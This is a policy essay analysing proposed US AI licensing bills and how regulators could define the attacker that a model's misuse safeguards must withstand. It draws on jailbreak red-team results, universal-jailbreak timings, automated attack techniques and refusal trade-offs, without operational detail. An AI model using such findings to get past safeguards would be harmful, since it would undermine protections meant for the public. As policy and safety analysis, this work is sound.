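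The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not require developers to get approval for a model, but they must publish a report that includes their risk assessments before or at the time of release. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model, but the statement covers only its identity, offices, owners and contacts. The licence that the bill creates is for the independent verification organisations that would assess the largest developers.

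Senator Maria Cantwell's framework comes closer to licensing models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the standards body NIST develop federal safety standards, and that companies release covered models only after an independent auditor, rather than a government official, confirms that the models meet those standards.

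*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 proposal that lists no author or organisation, would sort models by hazard level and require stronger safeguards at each level. It would require independent testing before deployment for AI used in high-risk military and intelligence work. For other models, it would rely on federal examiners to review safeguards while companies build them.

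| Proposal | Condition for release | Who sets the standard | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Testing against safety standards | Government | Government evaluators inside companies |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | A published report, but no approval | Commerce official sets minimum rules | Licensed verification organisations |
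| Cantwell's framework | Independent audit | NIST | Independent auditors |
| Hazard-scale framework | Safeguards that match the hazard level | NIST, national laboratories and other agencies | Federal examiners inside companies |

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a different proposal, under which a federal evaluator would have to examine each model but could not block its release. If the evaluator missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute concluded that the requirement would have force only if the evaluator had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. A strong reference adversary makes it harder to keep up. If the test calls for ten skilled attackers working for several months, no evaluator could finish it within a deadline of a few weeks.

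### Definitions of harm without an attacker

The July FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk in detail but does not describe an attacker. It defines the term as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could contribute by, for example, giving help "that is not publicly available" with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, but the definition does not specify who receives the help. If a model's safeguards stop a science student but not a well-funded team, careful readers could disagree about whether the model poses a catastrophic risk.

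The single-incident limit excludes some serious misuse. Suppose 40 criminals use the same jailbreak for separate cyber attacks that each cause $50 million in damage. The total is $2 billion, but if each attack counts as its own incident, none comes near the threshold. The definition therefore fits a few attackers who can cause one disaster better than many attackers who each do moderate harm.

The bill also sets a baseline for measuring uplift by excluding the risk from information that is publicly accessible in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore could not use this exclusion by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answers. This would help prevent risk from ratcheting up as each new model adds only a little to the risk from the last. But the phrase "not publicly available" in the main definition has no such qualification, so a developer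 might still argue that a free open-weight model has made the help public.

Under the bill, a developer has adequate safeguards, or "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. This test limits the remaining risk without describing the attacker, but the probability of catastrophe still depends on which attackers the assessor considers.

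In an invented case, a model's benefits are worth $5 billion a year and its only danger is an attack that would cost $100 billion.

| Attackers considered | Yearly chance of the attack | Expected harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices only | 1% | $1 billion | Acceptable |
| Novices and funded teams | 10% | $10 billion | Unacceptable |

The FRONTIER Act does not require the assessor to use either row. Its test is also more lenient towards useful products than nuclear law is. A model with large enough benefits could pass with weak safeguards, whereas the NRC cannot consider cost when it decides how much protection is adequate.

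The bill does account for changes in an attacker's access. Its examples of a "substantial modification" include offering a new fine-tuning capability and releasing a model's weights, if either makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The developer would then have to publish a new report, so it could not rely indefinitely on tests of its chat product after letting customers train the model.

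The standards section of Cantwell's framework also lists dangers, including AI-enabled cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but no attackers. It calls for specialised standards for open-source models to reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse. Those standards would probably need a different reference adversary, one who already has the model weights.

The hazard-scale framework has the same gap for a different reason. It is modeled on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels, which rank materials or activities by how dangerous they are. A laboratory that handles the deadliest viruses needs the highest biosafety level whether or not anybody wants to steal them. Nuclear plants have a separate design basis threat that describes potential attackers.

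An AI hazard scale would rank what a model could do, much like a capability threshold. The framework's examiners would test whether a model's safeguards match its risk and protect it "from theft and misuse", so they would still need to know how capable a thief or misuser to assume. RAND's security levels could partly fill this gap, since they rank protection by the attacker it should stop. The agencies could then pair each hazard level with an attacker class for theft and write a separate definition of the misuser.

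The framework also proposes testing its levels against real incidents. This would be a useful check on whether the scale fits past harms, but it could miss attackers who have not yet appeared or been caught.

Anthropic has also drafted a bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would let the government block a model only to prevent an imminent and foreseeable disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or the model escaping its developer's control. The thresholds are close to those in the July FRONTIER Act, but the reported list of dangers is shorter. It omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it would not cover a person seeking help with a nerve agent, however capable that person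 was.

The reported thresholds contain much less detail about attackers than Anthropic's safety policy does. A statute is much harder to change than a company's policy, which is a good reason for Congress to leave such details to a regulator.

### Who would choose the attacker

Under the July FRONTIER Act, three parties could define an attacker. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and would have to review them at least once a year. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for assessments. Verification organisations would propose their own "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" when they applied for a licence. Developers would choose the risk thresholds in their frameworks.

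The Under Secretary could use these powers to define a single reference adversary for everyone, but the bill does not require it. If the regulations left it out, one verification organisation might test safeguards against novices with published jailbreaks, while another might test them against experienced jailbreakers with large budgets. Developers would hire their own assessors, so they would have a reason to prefer the first.

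The bill partly guards against this. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the organisation is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. The Under Secretary must make rules on conflicts of interest, and government auditors would report every year on how independent the organisations were. These measures would probably stop an assessor from using an absurdly weak attacker. They would be less effective against small differences between plans that all seemed reasonable when the Under Secretary approved them.

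An assessor must keep up with new attacks to get and keep its licence. Each applicant must explain how its methods will keep pace with changes in frontier models, and the Under Secretary must revoke its licence after finding that "evolution of technology" has made those methods obsolete. An assessor would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had not followed its advice.

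The threat of losing its licence matters because the assessor would otherwise face little liability in court. The bill protects it from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless its wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An assessor that honestly chose too weak an attacker would not have to compensate them.

The bill would require one of these assessors only for very large developers, which it defines as companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years. A smaller developer could release the weights of a model that is just as dangerous in a misuser's hands without such an assessment, although it would still have to publish a report.

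Regulations under the bill would go through the usual US public notice and comment, where outside experts could point out a weak definition but developers could also argue for one. The Under Secretary could separate threat assessment from industry comment, as GAO advised the NRC to do, without any change to the bill.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government more control over the decision, since Hashim and colleagues describe both its safety standards and its evaluators as the government's own. One agency could then keep a single definition of the attacker and compare results across companies. But most of the draft's requirements would take effect only after 18 months, so a definition written early in that period could be outdated before anyone used it in a required test.

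The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, require companies to limit how quickly their models become more capable. This could give evaluators more time to update their tests, but it would not slow the discovery of new attacks on models already in use.

A court could end up defining the reference attacker instead. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft from Senate negotiators that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. In other areas of law, a court applying such a duty usually considers whether a company took reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. The court would decide which attackers the company should have expected only after one had succeeded. That may help victims, but it gives developers little guidance on how to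 test their safeguards before release.

### After someone defeats a safeguard

A licensing regime also needs a procedure for safeguards that fail after approval. The July FRONTIER Act requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. The definition includes unauthorised access to the weights, loss of control over a model and harm from a catastrophic risk. It does not include the discovery of a jailbreak, even a universal one, unless it leads to one of these. A developer could therefore learn that its biology safeguards had failed without having to report it under this rule.

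A verification organisation might still uncover the problem, because the developer must give it access to any information it reasonably needs. If new information convinces it that the developer's safeguards are no longer adequate, the bill sets these deadlines:

| Latest day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The organisation concludes that its earlier finding is no longer valid |
| 3 | It refers the case to the Commerce Secretary, if the catastrophic risk is imminent |
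| 7 | It sends a supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary |
| 14 | The developer describes its response to the organisation |
| 21 | The organisation gives an opinion on whether the response is adequate |
| 28 | The developer sends its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary |

The deadlines run from the date the organisation reaches its conclusion, which may be long after someone finds the jailbreak. Four weeks is quick for a regulator, but a novice can copy a published jailbreak in a day. Most developers would presumably fix the problem sooner to protect their reputations. The deadlines matter more when a developer disputes the finding or has no fix.

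The bill requires a developer to explain what it will do about a recommended repair, but not to make the repair. It leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The regulator also grants no approval that it could later withdraw, as a European certification body can.

The Commerce Secretary could use an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could take effect before the Secretary made a full finding, and would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding. A company that broke an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

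The Secretary's orders could suspend one way of using a model, such as fine-tuning, while leaving its chat product available. They could also depend on whether particular safeguards were in place, so a company could resume service once it had repaired its filters.

A universal jailbreak would not automatically justify such an order. The Secretary would need to know who could use it, how long it would keep working and whether the answers it produced would help them cause harm. Without an existing definition of the attacker, officials would have to choose one during an emergency, while the developer's lawyers disputed their choice.

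The bill offers one way to avoid this. If the Secretary has already published methods for assessing such risks, staff must complete a technical assessment using those methods before a full finding. The methods could specify the reference adversary in advance. The Secretary could still issue a provisional order before staff finish the assessment, which would be useful if a jailbreak were spreading quickly.

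An order would do much less about weights that people have already downloaded. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted with them. It would also cover altered versions of the model, including fine-tuned ones, but it would not bind a stranger using a downloaded copy independently.

Other proposals also rely heavily on emergency powers. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary halt models almost immediately after it became law, long before most of its other measures took effect. A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), it would also require companies to build the technical means to do so. Without those means, a developer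 could not carry out an order quickly.

In Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess companies and their models. The evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. As in the FRONTIER Act, this deadline does not ensure that the evaluator learns about a new jailbreak quickly. Companies could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results.

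In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the Commerce Department would effectively become the only agency able to stop such a model. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the proposals as "sensible policies".

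The July FRONTIER Act has a similar restriction, however. Its emergency orders would be the only way for the federal government, including the President, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This protects developers from improvised orders under unrelated laws. It also makes the definition's wording more important, because officials would have no other way to limit a model if a dangerous kind of misuse fell outside it.

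### Laws that do not require a licence

Several existing laws and codes affect how developers think about attackers without requiring approval for their models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the clearest provision. Signatories that develop the most capable models must set a security goal that names the threat actors their security measures should stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who are not working for a state.

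The code treats misuse separately and requires safeguards that can withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. Under the code, developers testing a model should also be able to draw out its capabilities as well as realistic misusers could. This is closer to a reference adversary than anything in the July FRONTIER Act, but the developer still supplies most of the details, so two companies could both comply while preparing for quite different attackers.

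California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Large AI companies must publish documents about their safety practices and report severe incidents to the state's emergency services office, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025). The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the state's attorney general seek civil penalties. A whistleblower could be especially useful if the attacker described in a company's published documents was much weaker than the one its staff worried about.

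New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also relies on published safety information and incident reports. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier model safety bill in 2026, shortly before the federal proposals began to appear.

Federal law could prevent states from going further. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas. For example, states could not have required a certificate or other approval before a model's release in order to reduce catastrophic risk, so a state could not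 have created its own AI licence with its own reference adversary.

All three December 2026 proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable political shift. A state could require safeguards against a stronger attacker than the federal government did. Because developers usually offer the same model nationwide, the strictest large state might in practice set the national standard. But if states defined their attackers in incompatible ways, developers would have to run several sets of tests with results that were hard to compare.

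### Approval by the executive branch

The federal government has already influenced releases without a licensing law. Shortly before 4 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. But the Commerce Department also imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model because of a vulnerability whose seriousness was disputed. LawAI, a legal research organisation, concluded that whether this decision was wise depended on whose account of the vulnerability was correct. It criticised the government for using improvised and possibly questionable legal powers and for giving the company no due process.

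A reference adversary would have made the dispute more specific, though it might not have ended it. Officials and the company could have argued about how much skill, time and money an attacker needed to exploit the vulnerability, and whether the attacker would gain anything dangerous. They could have compared the answers with a limit set before anyone found the vulnerability.

Export controls are also a poor way to choose which attackers to guard against, because they restrict people by country and nationality. They could cut off a harmless customer abroad while leaving a dangerous novice in the United States with full access. Judging attackers by their capabilities, as the NRC does, would make more sense.

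OpenAI launched its next major release, GPT-5.6, in a limited preview at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Only a small group of trusted partners had access, and OpenAI had told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for broad release.

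The preview reduced misuse risk by limiting who could use the model, even if its safeguards stayed the same. After the broad launch, the safeguards had to work against a much larger and less trustworthy group of users. Tests that assumed that only a few vetted partners had access would have been a poor basis for approving that launch.

The Center for American Progress described the clearance as formalising government approval for the public release of frontier models. It put "voluntarily" in quotation marks when describing OpenAI's agreement, because the company had seen what happened to Anthropic. That account of the pressure on OpenAI is plausible, but a request is legally different from a licence. It does not require the company to meet a published standard or the government to make a formal finding that outsiders can examine or challenge.

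Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. If it also required a published reference adversary, outsiders could check whether Anthropic and OpenAI had to meet the same standard. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Without a common definition of the attacker, each auditor will have to choose its own.

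## The argument that no bounded adversary can support a licence

Even if every auditor tested safeguards against the same attacker, the results could soon be out of date, because people keep finding better ways to attack AI models. This suggests an argument that no definition of the attacker, however careful, can support a licence:

1. By granting a licence, a regulator asserts that the safeguards will withstand the reference adversary for as long as the licence runs.
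2. After approval, an attacker with the same skill and money becomes able to do more.
3. Nobody can set a limit on this growth in advance.
4. The regulator cannot rely on the safeguards to keep pace.
5. The regulator therefore has no support for the assertion when making it.

This reconstruction joins points that several authors have made separately. Blaze made the second point about safes when he wrote that their ratings hold only if tools stop improving. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), the UK's AI Security Institute describes independent evaluations as a snapshot and the science as too young to certify that a system is safe. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, attribute the field's lack of stable scientific consensus to rapid technological change. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, a memo on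 US policy, write that existing methods cannot adequately measure how well safeguards work.

Developers concede part of the argument too. Anthropic, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), calls it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats it as likely that any model will have some universal jailbreaks. Even so, Rosen and Covino recommend a federal system for accrediting outside auditors, and Anthropic asks for strong rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

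The conclusion follows only if an attacker could gain enough during the licence term to overcome the margin by which the safeguards passed. Safeguards that barely passed might fail within a week, while those that passed easily might hold for the whole of a short licence.

### What the regulator has to assert

A regulator could try to avoid predictions by certifying only a past event. For example, it could certify that ten skilled testers spent the three months up to 1 March looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. Later discoveries can't make that statement false. A safe's burglary rating works in much the same way.

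But a licence lets the developer offer the model from 2 March onwards. The test supports that permission only if the regulator has some reason to think the reference adversary will do no better over the following months than the testers did. The argument's premise that a licence needs a claim about the future is therefore correct.

A licence can rest on a weaker claim than the argument assumes. US nuclear law requires adequate rather than absolute protection, and the NRC licenses plants to run for decades without predicting every weapon that might be used against them. An AI regulator could likewise find that safeguards will probably hold, if the law set out how probable this had to be. Critics would then have to show that nobody can reasonably estimate how much attackers will improve during the licence term, which is harder than showing that nobody can be certain.

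How the definition describes the adversary's tools also matters. If it gives a novice only the jailbreaks and AI tools that exist on the day of approval, his abilities never grow and the finding may stay true for years, but it would have little bearing on real novices, who will use whatever is available. If the definition lets him use new tools as they appear, the finding stays relevant but can become false as soon as one is released. A licence meant to protect the public needs the second kind of definition, so the rest of the argument has to be taken seriously.

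Regulators also need to define what counts as defeating a safeguard. Within days of releasing Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic was disputing a claim that someone had jailbroken it, SecurityWeek reported. On 12 June, after Amazon researchers reported a way past the model's cyber safeguards, the US government imposed its export controls. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

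According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique got Fable 5 to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Less capable models could find the same flaws, and all eight that the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Fable 5's safeguards failed within three days if failure means giving any answer they should have blocked, but on Anthropic's account they held if failure means giving the user a dangerous ability unavailable elsewhere. The argument is much stronger under the first definition, because minor failures are common and almost impossible to rule out.

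The second definition has its own difficulty because it depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to block searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot find, while treating easier searches as low-risk. As those other models improve, fewer answers count as dangerous. A regulator using this definition would have to update what it counts as a failure as well as its idea of an attacker.

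### How the same attacker becomes more capable

An attacker with fixed skill and money can still gain as new methods appear, known methods spread, and AI help gets cheaper. A regulator can anticipate some of these gains much better than others.

New methods are the hardest to anticipate. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A regulator that approved a model in January after human testers failed to break it would have had no evidence of how well the model resisted this technique. Cryptographers can sometimes prove limits that hold even against attacks nobody has invented, but no such proof exists for misuse safeguards.

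A regulator might still estimate how often serious new methods appear. If they arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, the chance that none appears during a licence of T years is e^(−λT). With an invented rate of two a year, the results are:

| Length of licence | Chance that no serious new method appears |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 85% |
| 3 months | 61% |
| 6 months | 37% |
| 1 year | 14% |
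| 5 years | 0.005% |

On these figures, a regulator could reasonably expect a finding to last a month but not a year. The rate would be uncertain, because the public record of discoveries is short and people with harmful plans have no reason to report what they find. Not every new method would defeat every model. Still, the table shows that the premise about unlimited growth mainly undermines long licences.

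The spread of known methods is easier to handle. Publication can make a novice far more capable in a day, but only up to the level of the best method anyone already knows. A regulator can therefore allow for this by testing the model against a novice who has every known jailbreak, including those testers have found and kept private. This is as pessimistic as the smart card evaluators' assumption about sharing, but it means later publication of those jailbreaks cannot undermine the finding.

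Cheaper AI help falls in between, because it follows trends that researchers can measure but have not predicted well. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes tests of scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in stages. AISI's best scaffold matched a basic scaffold's performance on hacking tasks with about 13% of the token budget. An attacker who obtained such software could make nearly eight times as many attempts with the same model and the same money.

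AI can also make up for a lack of skills other than jailbreaking. AISI found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts with only the internet. The study tested written plans, not laboratory work. Still, once such help is common, real novices may no longer fit a definition of "novice" that assumes they cannot plan an experiment.

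Forecasts have a discouraging record. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A regulator planning a one-year licence in November would have expected task length to grow by a factor of about 2.8 (2^(12/8)). Three months later the same calculation would have given 5.9, and the two later models suggested that this was also too low.

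These figures are only a rough guide to jailbreaking, because they measure how well models hack, not how easily someone can get past a model's safeguards. AISI had also presented eight months as an upper limit on the doubling time, so faster growth did not contradict its estimate. But that limit gives only the slowest likely rate of improvement, and a regulator needs a limit on how fast attackers could improve.

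So the second premise is true, and the third is true of new methods and probably of AI help over any long period. A regulator can make a reasonable allowance for both over a few months, though that allowance could be wrong.

### Whether safeguards keep pace

Attackers' progress matters less if safeguards improve just as quickly. The best-known measurement comes from AISI, which recorded how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. AISI counted an attack as universal if it made the model comply with a high proportion of the requests that its training should have made it refuse. The experts took 10 minutes on the first system, where a publicly known weakness worked. They took more than seven hours on the second, about forty times as long, because they had to develop a new jailbreak.

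Later results are less encouraging, although they come from different tests.

| System | Domain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of the two systems, 2024–25 | Biology | Universal jailbreak in 10 minutes |
| Later of the two systems, 2024–25 | Biology | Universal jailbreak in over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | Cyber | Universal jailbreaks in every round of AISI's testing, often within hours |
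| GPT-6 Astra, summer 2026 | Mainly cyber | Four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

In the GPT-5.6 tests, AISI could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the filters' decisions as they happened. Real attackers can see none of this, so they would probably need longer, but OpenAI does not estimate how much longer. The jailbreaks found in the tests appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact, and some kept working throughout long tasks such as finding flaws and developing ways to exploit them. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

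The result is striking because OpenAI had itself run over 700,000 chip-hours of automated searches for such weaknesses. The best universal jailbreak from these searches at first succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. This shows that a developer can fix a particular weakness, but also that a large search by one team may reveal little about what another team can find.

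The private companies that tested GPT-6 Astra also had some inside information, including feedback on what each safeguard blocked. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a qualifying jailbreak had to make the model do things that OpenAI's policies forbid while leaving it capable enough to be useful. The companies didn't find one, which is a good sign. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and OpenAI then addressed them. It is hard to say whether Astra would have withstood the AISI team that broke GPT-5.6.

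Even a fortyfold improvement may leave a safeguard well short of the standard. If a jailbreak takes seven hours and an expert charges $200 an hour, it costs $1,400. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* gives its novice up to $30,000, enough for 150 hours. The effort would have to rise roughly another twentyfold before he could not afford it. A regulator therefore needs to consider how strong safeguards are as well as how fast they are improving.

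Progress in biology is also weak evidence of progress in other areas. Davies said his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributes the difference to companies' investment in guarding against a narrow set of dangers. A licence covering several domains would be only as good as the safeguards in the weakest one.

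Safeguards can also get weaker from one model to the next. OpenAI tested several of its models on a fixed set of jailbreaks, with the filters around the models switched off. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each model refused.

| Type of request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
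| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor on high-risk biology, by a margin that chance would not easily explain. The other two differences between these models are too small to mean much. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released 19 days after Astra, did worse than Astra in every row. A regulator who had approved Astra could not assume that the company's next release was as well protected.

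The older models' very low scores need careful interpretation because OpenAI generated the attacks with AI models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so the test favours attacks that work on those models. It does not measure how well GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol resists ordinary attackers, who also face the filters. The scores do show how badly a model can do against attacks tailored to it, which are closer to what a determined attacker would try.

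Safeguards do not improve automatically as models become more capable. When AISI compared models' scores on a test of scientific reasoning with their resistance to attacks in a public contest, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort developers put into them. The sceptic can argue that a company under commercial pressure may reduce that effort. One reply is that a regulator can require it.

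The fourth premise is therefore right about safeguards that nobody maintains, and about most open-weight models, because the developer cannot fix downloaded copies. For a model on the developer's own servers, the outcome depends on whether the developer finds and fixes jailbreaks before they do much harm. Anthropic had a new filter ready 18 days after the export controls began, and it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. But Anthropic's draft severity scale also allows for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability of the model and would take a long time to fix.

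### How each kind of bound ages

The argument affects the three ways of bounding an adversary differently.

| What the licence limits | Effect of a new attack | What the regulator must keep up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | The model still passes, but the list no longer covers the main danger | The list |
| Resources | The requirement still makes sense, but old tests no longer show that the model meets it | The tests |
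| Remaining risk | The calculated risk may be too low | The tests and the estimates of how many attackers there are and what they do |

A list of methods goes out of date fastest, because developers train their models against known attacks while attackers look for others. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack to pursue 7,826 harmful goals. The models blocked almost all the static attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way. Most of the successes came from adaptive attacks, which changed in response to the models' answers. If the models had been tested only against a list of disguises, both would have looked nearly perfect.

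OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra had a similar result. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no working exploits on a standard test, but searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that needed fixing. A regulator relying only on the old jailbreaks would have approved the model without learning about the new ones.

A limit on resources lasts longer. "A novice with $30,000 and the tools of the day" means much the same in 2026 and 2028, and the regulator does not have to rewrite it whenever someone invents a jailbreak. But a test from 2026 becomes a less reliable guide each month to what that novice can do. AISI recommended in 2024 that evaluators test a system again when outsiders discover new ways to get round safeguards. The legal standard can therefore stay the same while the evidence that a system meets it goes out of date. This is convenient for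 a regulator because repeating a test is much easier than amending a law.

Under a limit on remaining risk, the regulator also has to estimate how many people will attack. In a hypothetical example, 200 people a year make a serious attempt, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 2% a year. If a war or a widely shared post raises the number of attempts to 2,000, the chance rises to about 18%, even though the safeguards work as well as before. Repeated red-team tests would not detect this change.

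The estimate of the licensed model's risk can also fall because most attackers have moved to a rival's model that is easier to jailbreak, in which case the public is no safer.

### Attackers can use another model

A different objection applies even if the regulator's finding is correct for the whole term. The finding concerns one model, and an attacker who cannot get past that model's safeguards can use another.

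There is good evidence that attackers have alternatives. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took experts many hours to break. FAR.AI's cost estimates differed just as sharply between companies. Attackers can also use open-weight models. In July 2026, AISI reported that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Rosen and Covino put China's AI ecosystem, which produces many of the strongest open models, seven to eight months behind the American frontier.

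A regulator can deal with part of this by requiring every developer above a certain capability to meet the same standard, so that attackers gain nothing by switching between licensed models. Attackers could still switch to foreign or open models. AISI doubts that anyone can ensure good safeguards on every system that reaches a given capability, because the cost of building such a system falls quickly. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems delay misuse, and it calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". Software companies can use the delay to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools, and governments can use it to prepare for other kinds of misuse.

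The buffer also weakens the original argument. If open models catch up in about seven months, safeguards on a closed model do most of their good in those seven months. A regulator then has much less reason to predict how the safeguards will perform over five years. It has to support the claim that they will hold until the same help is available elsewhere, and there is much better evidence for claims about a period that short.

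This reply works best for cyber attacks, where AISI has measured the gap and defenders can repair software fairly quickly. It is weaker for biological weapons, since a society may need far longer than seven months to improve its defences against a pandemic. The buffer also disappears if someone steals the weights and publishes them, and it helps only if someone uses the time. A regulator that relied on the buffer would have to keep measuring how far behind the alternatives were, and might find that the gap had narrowed again.

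A licence can still be useful when a weaker safeguard exists somewhere, though sceptics could argue otherwise. Some attackers will not know which model is easiest to jailbreak, some will settle for a less capable one and fail, and a model several months behind may lack the ability that made the newest one dangerous. In the case of Fable 5, blocking the Amazon technique gained little, on Anthropic's account, because other models gave the same answers. Blocking hacking skills that only the newest models had would have gained much more.

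### Strict adversaries and useful models

A regulator worried about future attacks might specify a very strong adversary, so that the safeguards pass with a large margin. The objection is that this could keep useful models off the market or make them refuse harmless requests.

In the extreme case, a licence would require that an expert team with inside information find no universal jailbreaks, which would amount to a ban. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the end of 2025, so none of those systems would have qualified. Some people would welcome a ban on models that dangerous, but a legislature that wants one should pass it openly rather than leave a regulator to impose it through the definition of an attacker.

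Short of a ban, developers would probably meet a stricter standard by blocking more requests. Anthropic already sets its cyber filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The new filter that followed the Amazon report also blocks more routine coding and debugging. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models, and accepts that this causes friction for ordinary users.

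SecureBio's test of biology safeguards gives some idea of the trade-off.

| Model | Requests it should refuse: share refused | Harmless requests: share refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

If harmful requests are rare, stricter safeguards can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that 100 of every million biology requests are harmful, and that the test's percentages apply to these requests. Moving from Sol's safeguards to Astra's would then block about 17 more harmful requests and about 37,000 more harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what people could have done with the 17 answers. It probably is if they could have obtained a recipe for a pandemic virus, but not if the answers contained only information found in any textbook.

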